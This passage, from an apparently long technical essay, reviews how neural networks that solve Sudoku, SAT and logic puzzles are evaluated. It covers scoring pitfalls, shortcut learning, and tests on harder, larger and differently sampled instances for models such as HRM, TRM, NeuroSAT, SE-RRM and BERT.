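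ARC Prize tested how much HRM gained from other tasks by training it on the 400 evaluation tasks alone, leaving out 560 others. It scored 31%, down from 41% with the full data. ARC Prize concludes that most of the score comes from fitting the particular tasks in the evaluation, and that transfer between tasks has limited benefits. The second conclusion goes somewhat too far, because training on some of the 400 tasks can still improve results on others. ARC Prize didn't have time to train on each task separately, but guessed that HRM would then score about 21%, like an existing method that trains this way. If the guess is right, about half of HRM's score depends on learning from several tasks together.

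Augmentation also mattered a great deal. HRM trained on up to 1,000 variants of each task, made by changes such as rotating the grid or swapping colours. At test time, it took a vote over its answers to the variants. About 300 variants gave nearly the full score, and 30 came within 4% of it. More variants in training helped more than more votes. The network learns from the rotations and colour swaps which changes leave a rule intact, so some of what looks like inference from two or three examples comes from the people who chose the augmentations.

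These experiments refute the claim that HRM's hierarchy was responsible for its scores, but not the scores themselves. HRM's 55.0% on Sudoku is therefore evidence about repeated refinement and the training that goes with it, but provides little evidence about slow and fast reasoning.

### Puzzles with several solutions

If a puzzle has several solutions, checking a system's answer against only one of them can mark a valid answer wrong. A perfect solver that picked among ten solutions with equal probability would score 10% on average. A Sudoku puzzle with 16 givens may have as many as 10,000 solutions, and two of them can differ in 61 of the 65 blank cells.

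Using this comparison in a loss is more harmful than using it in a score, because the loss trains the network away from correct answers. *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which the answer has two bits and both (0, 1) and (1, 0) are correct. The obvious approach is to add the losses for the two targets. A network that gives each bit of (0, 1) a probability of 0.9 then has a loss of about 0.2 for the first target and 4.6 for the second, or 4.8 in total. A network that gives every bit a probability of ½ has a loss of about 1.4 for each target, or 2.8 in total. Training therefore favours the second network, which cannot reliably produce either answer, over the first, which has found a valid solution.

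Nandwani and colleagues first tested a published recurrent relational network, which passes messages between cells. It solved 96% of puzzles with one solution but fewer than 25% of those with several. They counted any valid solution as a success, so the drop seems to be a real failure and not an artefact of scoring. The network's training puzzles all had one solution, so it had never had to choose between valid solutions. The 96% result still holds for puzzles with one solution, but the network cannot complete every grid the rules allow.

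One remedy is to compare the prediction only with the closest correct solution. In the two-bit example, the confident network then has a loss of 0.2, and training no longer pushes it to become less certain. The closest solution isn't always the best one to train on, so Nandwani and colleagues also trained a second network to choose the target. Across Sudoku and two other puzzles, this improved accuracy by up to 21 points over simpler training methods. Since the solving network had the same design throughout, that part of the failure came from the loss, not from what the network could represent.

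### Counting cells instead of puzzles

The repaired SATNet got 98.4% of cells right but still failed on more than a third of the boards, which shows how far cell accuracy can overstate solving. Scoring single bits, which the second NeurIPS reviewer suggested as a more tolerant alternative, would be worse. Only one of the nine bits in each cell is true, so a system that marked every bit false would get 88.9% of them right without placing a single digit.

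Counting the givens as correct cells has a similar effect in symbolic Sudoku. With an average of 36.2 givens per board, a system that copied them and filled the blanks at random would score about 51%. Cell accuracy is still useful for tracking a system's progress before it can solve whole boards, as in the middle stage of the SATNet repair. It is misleading when a paper reports it as the share of puzzles solved or doesn't specify which cells it counts.

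### Checks that would have caught these errors

A plot of the digit reader's accuracy next to the share of solved boards would have revealed the leakage in SATNet. The reader became accurate before the SATNet layer had learned the rules, which couldn't happen if the reader learned digits only through the rules. A more direct check is to freeze the SATNet layer at its random starting values and train only the reader. If it still learns the digits, the labels must be reaching it by some route other than the rules. Training with several random seeds would have exposed the bug in the gradient calculation, or at least shown that something was wrong.

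Wang, Li and colleagues needed to compare HRM with a transformer that had the same outer steps, training procedure and data, and ideally used the same amount of computation. The transformer they used lacked several of HRM's features, so they could not tell which feature mattered. Retraining HRM without each data source in turn would also have shown how much the evaluation tasks' own demonstration pairs contributed to its score.

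Reporting whole-puzzle accuracy next to the score of a trivial system that copies the givens and guesses the rest makes it hard to mistake correct cells for solved puzzles. For puzzles with several solutions, a program should test each answer against the rules instead of comparing it with one stored solution. The program must also check that the answer keeps all the givens, because otherwise a network that ignored the puzzle and always output the same valid grid would get a perfect score.

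## Tests on harder instances

If a shortcut works on one source of puzzles, testing on more puzzles from that source may not expose it. One way to expose it is to keep the rules the same and make the puzzles harder. If a network has learned only enough constraints to solve boards with 36 givens, it should fail on boards with 17, whereas a correct procedure should at worst need more time. *DART* (2026), which presents a method for training recurrent networks to go from easy problems to hard ones, lists two ways to make a problem harder: increase its size or give less information about it. Sudoku experiments mostly remove information, while experiments with SAT and mazes mostly increase the size.

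### Measures of difficulty

The number of givens is a good measure of difficulty when everything else about the puzzle stays the same. Palm and colleagues built their Sudoku dataset this way, starting from 49,151 puzzles with 17 givens and adding up to 17 digits from the solution to make easier versions. A correct extra digit can only help someone who solves by deduction, because all the earlier deductions remain possible. The count is much less informative for comparing unrelated puzzles, since many puzzles with 17 givens have direct solutions and some of the hardest known puzzles have more than 20.

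Sudoku-Extreme instead rates each puzzle by how often a fast conventional solver, tdoku, has to backtrack. This measures how much guessing is left once the solver's deductions run out, so the rating depends on the solver. A program with stronger deduction rules guesses less, and one that guesses in a different order may backtrack more on some puzzles and less on others.

Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, measure the length of the deductions. Their reference solver works in rounds. In each round it fills every cell that can hold only one digit, and every cell that is the only place left for some digit in its row, column or box. The number of rounds is the puzzle's chain depth. Suppose that the givens exclude every digit but 4 from the cell in row 1, column 1, and that three other cells have two options each:

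| Round | Cell | Options at the start | Digit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | row 1, column 1 | 4 | 4 | only option |
| 2 | row 1, column 6 | 4 or 7 | 7 | row 1 now has a 4 |
| 3 | row 8, column 6 | 7 or 9 | 9 | column 6 now has a 7 |
| 4 | row 8, column 2 | 2 or 9 | 2 | row 8 now has a 9 |

If nothing else in the grid settles these cells sooner, the solver needs four rounds, however many cells it can examine at once.

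A puzzle can have a high chain depth and few backtracks, or the reverse. A puzzle with 20 rounds of forced moves has a chain depth of 20, but a solver that makes the same deductions never has to guess or backtrack. When a puzzle does require guessing, the reference solver of Salvatori and Forasassi receives one correct digit whenever it is stuck, and then continues. The puzzle may therefore have a modest chain depth even if a searching program backtracks dozens of times.

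For random SAT, the usual measure is the number of clauses per variable. In random 3-SAT every clause has three conditions, so a random assignment satisfies a given clause with probability 7/8. With n variables and m clauses, the expected number of solutions is

$$2^{n}\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{m}.$$

A random 3-SAT formula with 100 variables has, on average, about 2⁴² satisfying assignments if it has 300 clauses, but only about 1/50,000 if it has 600. Large random formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable at about 4.27 clauses per variable. Conventional solvers typically take longest near that ratio, because formulas well below it have many solutions and those well above it lead to contradictions quickly.

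The ratio describes a whole distribution, so two formulas with the same ratio can differ enormously in difficulty. It is also a statistical cue, because away from the switch a classifier could predict satisfiability fairly well by counting clauses without looking at what they contain. Any system that gives only a yes-or-no answer could be using this shortcut, including the language models that researchers test on random 3-SAT.

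### Sudoku with fewer givens

Palm and colleagues trained their recurrent relational network, which passes messages between cells that must differ, on 180,000 puzzles spread evenly from 17 to 34 givens. After 32 rounds of messages, the number used in training, it solved 94.1% of the test puzzles with 17 givens, and accuracy quickly approached 100% as the number of givens rose. Even puzzles with 33 givens took about ten rounds. With 17 givens, accuracy was still rising at round 32, and running the network for 64 rounds raised it to 96.6%. A version with a single round solved none of the 17-given puzzles.

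This result is limited evidence of transfer, because the training set already contained 10,000 puzzles with 17 givens and the network extrapolated only to a larger number of rounds. The extrapolation is still informative, since a network that had learned a separate trick for each of its 32 rounds would have had none for round 33. Palm and colleagues also removed the information about each cell's row and column number, and accuracy at 64 rounds barely changed (96.7%). The network evidently relied on the links between cells rather than their positions in the grid.

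Yang, Lee and Park (2022) found much worse transfer from easy puzzles to hard ones in *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators*. They trained SATNet and a convolutional network on 80% of a set of 70,000 easy puzzles, which had 26 to 77 givens (43 on average). They gave SATNet the solutions but trained the convolutional network without them, using a loss that encodes the rules as a list of clauses. This loss rounds each output to true or false and penalises the clauses that the rounded outputs violate. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training treats it as if it left the value unchanged.

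| System | Source of the rules | Easy test puzzles (26–77 givens) | Palm's puzzles (17–34 givens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet | solved grids | 67.78% | 6.76% |
| Convolutional network | clauses in the loss | 93.70% | 27.37% |

SATNet's collapse could mean it had learned only some of the constraints, or that its approximate solver failed on sparse boards. Running the layer on the same boards with the correct rules written into its matrix would distinguish between the two explanations.

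The drop within each system is stronger evidence than the gap between them. SATNet did much better in its original test, even though those boards had fewer givens, so its 67.78% here is probably due to a poor fit with this dataset or a problem with this training run.

The convolutional network's result is more surprising, because its loss contained every rule and it still failed on almost three quarters of the harder puzzles. Even its score on the easy puzzles depends on filling in only the cell with the most confident prediction, then running the network again on the new board. When it had to fill all the blanks at once, it solved 2.38% of the easy puzzles. The score on Palm's puzzles presumably depends on the same step-by-step method. The network had therefore learned to find a safe next move far better than to complete a whole grid. On a sparse board, it may not be able to identify a safe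 move, and one wrong digit spoils the rest of the solution. Including the rules in the loss is evidently not enough for a network to learn a procedure for hard puzzles.

### Accuracy by chain depth

Salvatori and Forasassi also trained on Palm's puzzles, with the full range of givens, and sorted their results by chain depth. They compared two networks in which activity circulates around a loop of a few layers until it settles. The standard network settles once, over up to 1,500 passes around the loop. The recursive network is a tenth of the size and settles in up to 32 stages, each starting from the previous answer.

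With one attempt per puzzle, the standard network solved 68.2% of the test set and the recursive one 85.7%. On puzzles with a chain depth of 15 or more, they solved 18% and 45%. Both networks get much worse as the chains get longer, even though their training included puzzles with long chains.

The number of passes the standard network needed to settle on the correct solution rose closely with the puzzle's chain depth (a rank correlation of 0.85). Salvatori and Forasassi suggest that the network may carry out the deductions one after another. This is plausible, but the correlation excludes puzzles the network never solved, and a procedure very different from deduction might also need more passes on longer chains.

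For the recursive network, the correlation was only 0.32, and it solved 80% of the puzzles in the first stage. Part of this difference is probably due to measuring in stages, since the first stage alone runs 600 settling steps and could include many deductions.

They then gave each network 1,024 copies of every puzzle, with the digits relabelled differently in each, and kept the answer in which the network was most confident. The standard network now solved 97.2% and the recursive one 99.3%, and on the deepest puzzles they solved 87% and 95%. A network that treated all digits alike would give the same answer to every copy, so the extra copies would not help it. Many of the failures on hard puzzles must therefore depend on how the digits are labelled, which makes no difference under the rules of Sudoku. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* removes this dependence by design.

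### NeuroSAT on larger formulas

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) tests the other kind of difficulty, larger problems. It trains a network called NeuroSAT to predict whether a formula has a solution, using only the yes-or-no answer as the training signal. The network keeps a vector for every clause and every literal, which is a variable or its negation. In each iteration, every clause updates its vector from the literals it contains. Every literal then updates its vector from the clauses it appears in and from its negation. After the last iteration, the network gives each literal a score and averages the scores to make its prediction. All clauses share one update rule and all literals share another, so the same trained network can run on a formula of any size.

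Selsam and colleagues generated the training formulas in pairs. They added random clauses to a formula until a conventional solver found it unsatisfiable, then flipped one condition in the last clause to make it satisfiable again. Both formulas in a pair have the same number of clauses, so the clause-to-variable ratio can't distinguish them. With 40 variables, they differ in one condition out of about a thousand.

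NeuroSAT trained on formulas with 10 to 40 variables and ran for 26 iterations. On new 40-variable formulas, its accuracy was 85% overall, 96% on unsatisfiable formulas and 73% on satisfiable ones. It predicted "unsatisfiable" with low confidence until, on many satisfiable formulas, it switched over a few iterations to predicting "satisfiable" with high confidence.

After the jump, the vectors for the conditions formed two clusters. Selsam and colleagues read one cluster as true and the other as false, then tried the reverse, and obtained a valid solution for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. Anyone can check these solutions against the clauses without relying on the network's confidence.

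NeuroSAT solved under 10% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables in 26 iterations, and 25% when it ran four times as long. Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that conventional solvers are far more reliable. But guessing would almost never succeed at this size, and the gain from extra iterations indicates that the network had learned a search it could continue for many more iterations than it used in training.

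Given 512 iterations, NeuroSAT also solved 85% of 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encode problems about small graphs, such as colouring the nodes so that no two neighbours match. Survey propagation, a well-known message-passing method designed by hand, did not converge to a solution on any of them. These formulas had over two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable ones. But the graphs had only ten nodes each, so this result is better evidence of transfer to a new structure than of transfer to harder problems.

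The network that scored 85% had learned to search, but the same architecture learned something different from a second dataset, in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions. This network, called NeuroUNSAT, classified the test set with 100% accuracy. Selsam and colleagues believe that it was simply memorising the contradictions, and they found no sign of a general method for proving that a formula has no solution.

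### More steps for larger problems

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on easy examples of three types of problem, including mazes, then tested them on harder examples, letting them repeat the same block of layers more times. The recurrent networks generalized to the harder problems better than feed-forward networks, which have a fixed number of layers and so cannot run for longer.

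The mazes are images with a start and an end, and the network must mark every pixel on the best path between them. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduced this task with mazes of 9×9, 11×11 and 13×13, and counted an answer as correct only if every pixel was right. Larger mazes plausibly need more steps because each convolutional block passes information only a short distance, and a dead end on one side of the maze can determine the route on the other.

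Running a network for longer can also make its answer worse, because it may reach the right answer and then drift away from it. Researchers call this overthinking. Schwarzschild and colleagues avoided much of the damage by taking the answer from the iteration at which the network was most confident, though this doesn't stop the drift itself.

Bansal, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2022) proposed a remedy in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. They feed the original problem back into the network at every iteration, so that later steps still have access to it. In training, they also run the network for a random number of steps and then train it to improve the resulting state. This gives the network no information about how many steps have passed, so it is less likely to learn behaviour that suits only a particular step, such as step 5 or step 20.

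Palm and colleagues had made similar choices for Sudoku. Their network also receives the givens in every round. When they scored only the last round in training instead of every round, the network was harder to train, performed worse and did not converge.

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) connects success on harder problems to path independence. Given enough steps, a path-independent network settles into the same final state for a problem wherever it starts. It can recover from a bad intermediate state, and extra steps shouldn't move it away from an answer once it has settled, though it may settle on the same wrong answer every time. TRM lacks this property on hard Sudoku puzzles, because starting it from different random states and taking a vote among the answers raises its score.

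The maze results are less general than they first appeared. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) found that these networks are subject to goal misgeneralization: they learn a goal that coincides with the intended one only on the training data. In a maze without loops, only one route connects the start and the end, so a network can find it by blocking off dead ends until nothing else is left. This works for a maze of any size. If the maze has loops, though, several routes remain, and the method cannot choose the shortest.

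Training on more diverse mazes fixed some of the failures that Knutson and colleagues found, but it did not improve extrapolation to harder mazes. A network can therefore pass a demanding test on larger puzzles with a procedure that solves a different problem from the intended one.

### Running TRM for 512 steps

TRM normally stops after 16 outer steps. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, let it continue for 512 on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, all from a list of the hardest puzzles known to an enthusiasts' forum. They did no further training and used publicly available trained copies of TRM, one with attention and one without (the MLP version). They repeated the long run with a second attention network.

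| Network | Solved by step 16 | Solved by step 512 | Share of the initial failures solved later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 59.2% | 87.5% | 69.4% |
| MLP | 74.4% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Second attention network | 52.1% | 72.6% | 43.0% |

In the two networks that Krishna and colleagues studied in most detail, more than two thirds of the failures at step 16 were unfinished computations, a result they emphasise. The third row shows that this share varies a good deal between training runs.

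These percentages are cumulative. A puzzle counts as solved once the network produces the right grid, even if the network later changes it. Accuracy at a fixed stopping point counts only the puzzles that are right at that step, and the two figures could in principle differ enormously. Suppose a process had a 0.4% chance of producing the right grid at each step, regardless of its earlier grids. Over 496 extra steps it would produce the right grid at least once for about 86% of its puzzles, but at any given step only 0.4% of its grids would be right. The cumulative figure would then be useful only to someone who checked every grid against the rules and stopped at the first valid one.

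TRM, by contrast, almost always kept a solution once it had found one. The attention version solved 875 puzzles at some point and never lost 859 of them. It lost the other 16 for a while but had solved them again by step 512. At step 32, it had solved 660 puzzles at least once and was right on 659. The MLP version never lost a solution. Overthinking was therefore rare, and the two ways of counting give nearly the same scores for TRM.

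The network's late solutions look more like the result of search than of steady deduction. Krishna and colleagues measured how much the network's internal state changed at each step. In puzzles that took longer than 16 steps, the state kept changing at roughly the same rate until the solution appeared. At that step, the slow part of the state made a very large jump, its largest so far in over 99% of cases, and then the changes died down. A network working through a chain of deductions might instead settle gradually as fewer cells remained open. This evidence is indirect, because the size of the changes doesn't show what the network is computing.

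Difficulty ratings did not explain which puzzles took longer or went unsolved. For the attention network, the median rating was 27 backtracks for puzzles solved by step 16, 24 for those solved later and 20 for the 125 it never solved. Among the puzzles it did solve, it solved those with higher ratings very slightly earlier. For the MLP version, the rating had almost no connection with whether the network ever solved a puzzle.

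The rating's weak predictions are less surprising given that it counts the wrong guesses of one program, tdoku. TRM doesn't choose cells in tdoku's order or use its deduction rules, so a puzzle on which tdoku guesses luckily may still be hard for TRM. All 1,000 puzzles also come from a list of exceptionally hard ones, which leaves out easier puzzles, where the rating might have predicted more. And if TRM resembles the networks of Salvatori and Forasassi, some of its failures depend on how the digits are labelled, which doesn't affect the puzzle's difficulty. Krishna and colleagues did not measure chain depth, which might have tracked the solving time better.

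In a separate 16-step run, the second attention network left 469 puzzles unsolved. Its final grid for each of them broke a rule of Sudoku, so the wrong answers were easy to detect. Krishna and colleagues then kept the network's four most probable digits for each blank cell and used a backtracking program to search among them for a valid grid. This solved 223 of the 469 puzzles. The search hardly helped with only two or three digits per cell, so in most of these puzzles at least one correct digit ranked fourth or lower.

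### What success on harder puzzles establishes

Solving puzzles well beyond the training range is strong evidence that a network is not relying on memorised answers or on cues that hold only in easy puzzles. If the network solves more puzzles when run for more steps, it must also have learned something it can usefully repeat. NeuroSAT and TRM both meet this standard on at least some problems. Meeting it does not reveal what they repeat, and as the maze results show, a procedure that scales well may depend on a feature that every test instance shares with the training data.

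Extra steps also complicate comparisons. A network that runs for 512 steps does 32 times the computation of one that stops at 16, and even a poor search method does better with more time. Selsam and colleagues and Krishna and colleagues both report accuracy at the original number of steps alongside the longer run, which separates what the network can solve quickly from what it solves only with more steps.

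A poor score on hard puzzles is more difficult to interpret than a good one. The cause may be weak search, as it was when He and Wu gave standard local search methods the exact rules. Or the network may have trained on boards so easy that it never needed some of the rules.

A network that solves hard puzzles can still fail on easy ones, as HRM did on puzzles with one blank cell. A difficulty scale designed for people or conventional solvers may not rank puzzles by how hard they are for a network.

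Palm's dataset would allow a cleaner experiment than the transfer test of Yang and colleagues, whose easy and hard puzzles came from different collections. Researchers could train a network only on the versions with 26 to 34 givens and test it on those with 17 to 25, made from puzzles it had never seen. The training and test puzzles would then come from the same pool and differ systematically only in how many digits are missing. If the constraints the network learned can be read out, researchers could also run an exact solver on them to see whether any remaining failures came from the learned rules or from the search.

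## Tests with new sizes, symbols, samplings and rules

A network that solves harder 9×9 puzzles may still rely on a feature that all 9×9 puzzles share. Cells in the same row must also differ on a 4×4 grid, and a valid deduction stays valid however the problem was generated. Changing the grid size, symbols or sampling method can therefore show whether a network depends on features that are irrelevant to the rules. Researchers can also change the rules themselves to test whether a system can reuse what it has learned.

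### A network without digit-specific weights

HRM and TRM, the small recurrent networks trained on Sudoku-Extreme, learn a separate vector for each digit. Nothing in their design links these vectors, so the networks have to learn from the training puzzles that the digits are interchangeable. They also cannot process a 16×16 puzzle, because they have no vectors for its extra symbols.

*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* introduces a variant, SE-RRM, in which every cell has one vector for each symbol it could hold. If a cell contains a 4, its slot for 4 starts with a learned vector d and its slots for the other digits start at zero. A cell that contains a 7 has the same d in its slot for 7. An extra slot with its own learned vector marks blank cells. Each layer then works in three stages:

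1. For each symbol separately, attention passes information between cells.
2. For each cell separately, attention passes information between symbols.
3. A small network processes every vector in the same way.

At the end, one shared formula turns each vector into a score, and the digit with the highest score fills the cell. Because no weight belongs to a particular digit, swapping 3 and 7 in the puzzle swaps them in the answer and changes nothing else. This property, called equivariance, also lets SE-RRM accept a larger grid, since new symbols only need more slots.

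The design suits Sudoku well because attention between cells can convey that a row already has a 4, and attention within a cell can convey that the cell holds only one digit. SE-RRM still has to learn which cells constrain one another, but it has more of the problem's structure built in than HRM and TRM do.

Guaranteed equivariance accounts for only part of SE-RRM's advantage over TRM. On 9×9 puzzles, SE-RRM solved 93.7% and TRM solved 71.9%. When the researchers gave each digit its own starting vector, which removes the guarantee, SE-RRM still solved 89.7%, so most of the gap must come from the extra axis or from other differences in design and training. Equivariance can also be the wrong assumption, as in mazes, where the symbols for walls, start and goal have different meanings. SE-RRM solved no mazes with the guarantee and 88.8% without it.

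### Results on other grid sizes

The researchers trained all three networks on the standard 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, with augmentation, and tested them on other grid sizes without further training. They used the attention version of TRM because the version with the best published score accepts only one size.

| Network | 4×4 solved | 4×4 cells correct | 9×9 solved | 16×16 solved | 16×16 cells correct | 25×25 solved | 25×25 cells correct |
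|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 0% | 29.19% | 63.53% | cannot run | – | cannot run | – |
| TRM | 0% | 45.88% | 71.94% | cannot run | – | cannot run | – |
| SE-RRM | 95.46% | 99.15% | 93.73% | 0% | 51.95% | 0% | 31.49% |

The 9×9 scores come from the full Sudoku-Extreme test set, but the other test sets are small, with 288 puzzles at 4×4, 216 at 16×16 and 42 at 25×25. A network that solves none of 42 puzzles could still have a true success rate of up to about 8%. The contrast at 4×4 is far too large to be due to chance.

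From this contrast, the paper concludes that HRM and TRM "did not learn the intrinsic Sudoku rules". The share of correct cells gives this some support, because it shows that neither network makes even the simplest use of the rules on these grids. The paper's margins of error imply about nine blanks per 4×4 puzzle. With that few, a solver that ruled out the digits already visible in a cell's row, column and box and guessed among the rest would fill roughly two thirds of the blanks correctly. TRM filled 46% correctly, and HRM filled 29%, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing among all four digits.

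But the smaller grid also changes how the networks' position encoding relates to rows and columns. HRM and TRM receive the grid as a list of cells, and their attention uses an encoding of how far apart two cells are in that list. When the grid is listed row by row, the cell directly below another comes nine places later in a 9×9 grid but four places later in a 4×4 grid. A network that learned that cells nine places apart must differ would have a correct column rule for 9×9 grids. On a 4×4 grid, the same rule would apply to the first cell of the top row and the second cell of the third row, which may hold the same digit. SE-RRM encodes row and column distances separately, so two cells in the same column have a column distance of zero on every grid.

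The boxes also change from 3×3 to 2×2, and the input doesn't indicate this. However, the box rule is a weaker constraint on the smaller grid. Of the 576 ways to fill a 4×4 grid that obey the row and column rules, 288 also obey the box rule. On a 9×9 grid, the box rule cuts about 5.5 × 10²⁷ possibilities to 6.7 × 10²¹, a factor of roughly 800,000. SE-RRM might therefore solve many 4×4 puzzles using only the row and column rules. Counting the test puzzles that have only one solution under those two rules would show how strongly its 95.46% score indicates that it uses the box rule.

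The same paper includes a TRM with the two-dimensional encoding, which solved 76.5% of 9×9 puzzles, and an SE-RRM with the one-dimensional encoding, which solved 95.4%. Testing both on 4×4 grids could separate the explanations, but the paper reports no such results. If this TRM also failed on 4×4 grids, position encoding could not be the whole explanation. Until someone runs this test, the zeros show that HRM and TRM did not learn the rules in a form that works on any grid size, but not that they lack the rules of the 9×9 puzzle.

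SE-RRM's results on larger grids are mixed. Random guessing would fill 6% of the blanks correctly on a 16×16 grid, but a fairer comparison is again to cross out visible digits before guessing. By a rough estimate, this would get 18% of the blanks right if a third of the cells are givens, and 34% if half are. On a 25×25 grid, it would get 12% to 24% right. What SE-RRM learned probably helps more on larger grids than crossing out does, but it didn't solve any of the puzzles. Some of the failure may come from stopping early. All the tests on larger grids used 16 outer steps, and on 9×9 puzzles SE-RRM's score rose from 93.7% to 98.8% when it ran for 128.

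### Strings 25 times longer than in training

Sudoku grids of different sizes differ in several ways at once, but He and Wu used a task in which only the length of the input changes. The system reads a string of instructions for rearranging five objects and reports the arrangement after each one. There are 120 possible arrangements and three kinds of instruction, one of which leaves everything in place. The system was trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 instructions, and a test string counted as correct only if every reported arrangement was right.

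| System | Exact at length 40 | Exact at length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Six-layer transformer | 14.3% | 0% |
| Transformer block repeated once per instruction | 68.2% | 0% |
| LSTM, which reads one instruction at a time | 99.9% | 85.8% |
| Learned list of forbidden combinations | 100% | 100% |

The six-layer transformer's failure fits the theory that shallow networks cannot track such shuffles at every length. The repeated transformer is deep enough but still fails, so depth alone is not sufficient. The LSTM rarely makes errors but still fails on some long strings. One error in about 6,500 steps would produce its score at length 1,000.

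He and Wu's own system records every combination of old arrangement, instruction and new arrangement that occurs in training, then forbids all the others. Only 360 combinations are correct, and the training strings contain roughly 200,000 steps. The system applies the same list at every position, so it works equally well on longer strings. However, He and Wu built in the assumption that each arrangement depends only on the previous one and the current instruction, which the neural networks had to learn.

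### The same logic problems, sampled differently

A subtler test than changing the length or grid size is to keep the same set of possible instances but change how often each kind occurs. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this with SimpleLogic, a set of short deduction problems in templated English. Each problem consists of facts, rules and a query, and the network must decide whether the query follows. For example, the facts might be "Alice is smart" and "Alice is cautious", and the rules "if smart and cautious, sad" and "if sad, quiet". The first rule proves that Alice is sad and the second that she is quiet, so the query "quiet" is true at a reasoning depth of 2. If no chain of rules proves the query, its label is false.

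Each problem has 5 to 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and a depth of 0 to 6. The adjectives have no meaning beyond the rules, so knowledge of English gives no advantage. In SAT terms, each rule is a clause, and propagation settles every query without guessing.

Zhang and colleagues tested BERT, an early transformer language model. They first proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most n − 2 steps, by constructing weights that make each layer do one round of deduction. They also built this network with BERT's standard 12 layers, and it solved every problem of depth up to 10. If a trained BERT fails on these problems, the cause is therefore not its size.

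Drawing problems uniformly would make a poor dataset, since over 99.99% of them would have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods. In the rule-first method, they chose how many facts and rules to include, drew them at random, and computed whether the query followed. In the label-first method, they assigned true or false to every adjective and drew facts and rules that agreed with those labels. Both methods can produce every problem in SimpleLogic, but with different frequencies. Each dataset contained 560,000 problems, spread evenly over the seven depths.

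| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Altered label-first | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

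The network trained on label-first problems failed most clearly. It was right on 99.0% of label-first problems of depth 6 but on only 53.0% of rule-first problems of depth 2, so the length of the deduction did not cause the errors. Its accuracy on rule-first problems rose with depth, which would be strange if the network made one deduction after another.

Training on both rule-first and label-first problems did not solve this. When Zhang and colleagues altered the label-first method so that queries tended to have more alternative proofs, the accuracy of the network trained on both fell to 55.2% at depth 6. They conclude that BERT "has not learned to reason". They are right that it did not learn the whole procedure, but the network trained on rule-first problems still got 99.3% of label-first problems right at depth 2. It may have learned a few steps of real deduction and relied on something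 else for longer chains.

### Cues that come from the logic itself

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical cues, such as the number of rules. Adding a rule can make an unprovable query provable but never the reverse, so queries tend to be true more often in problems with more rules. Among rule-first problems, about half the queries were true when there were 38 rules, compared with 92.7% when there were 80.

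The number of facts is a cue for the same reason. The average length of the rules is another, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one. These cues follow from how deduction works, not from careless data collection, and they exist in rule-first, label-first and uniform samples alike. But their strength differs between samples, so a network that has learned how much weight to give the number of rules in one sample will misjudge problems in another.

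To test this, Zhang and colleagues built a rule-first dataset in which the number of rules gave no information about the answer. For every number of rules up to 80, they discarded problems until half the answers were true, while keeping each number of rules as common as before. A network trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on label-first problems of depth 6, compared with 57.3% without balancing.

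The network trained on ordinary rule-first data dropped from 95.5% to 88.3% at depth 6 when tested on the balanced data. Zhang and colleagues say that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop. But the network trained on balanced data also did worse on balanced problems than on ordinary ones (94.4% against 97.0%), so the balanced problems seem somewhat harder in themselves, perhaps because an unprovable query among 80 rules is unusual. The difference between the two drops, 7.2 and 2.6 points, suggests that reliance on the number of rules accounts for roughly 4 or 5 points of the first drop.

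Removing several cues together quickly becomes expensive. Suppose that a share p of the problems with some combination of features has a true answer, and p is more than half. Balancing them means keeping all the false ones and an equal number of true ones, which is a share 2(1 − p) of the total. To end up with as many problems as before, one must generate

$$k=\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many. In the rule-first data, the cost rises as the combination becomes more specific:

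| Features of the problem | True answers | Problems to generate, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | about 5.5 |
| 15 facts, average length 2.65–2.75 | 97.5% | 20 |
| 15 facts, average length 2.65–2.75, 58 rules | 99.1% | about 56 |

The average counts facts as rules of length 1. Other combinations may be even more lopsided, and nobody has a complete list of cues to balance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing every cue is infeasible.

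The estimate of the computation required assumes that one generates random problems and discards most of them. Generating problems in matched pairs, as Selsam and colleagues did for NeuroSAT, would avoid some of this waste. In SimpleLogic, one could replace one condition in a rule so that a true query becomes false. Both versions would have the same numbers of facts and rules and the same average length, so none of these cues would distinguish true queries from false ones. Less obvious cues could remain, such as how often the query appears as the conclusion of a rule. Pairing would greatly reduce the computation needed to remove the known cues, but it would not guarantee that a network learns to deduce.

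### Words that exchange roles

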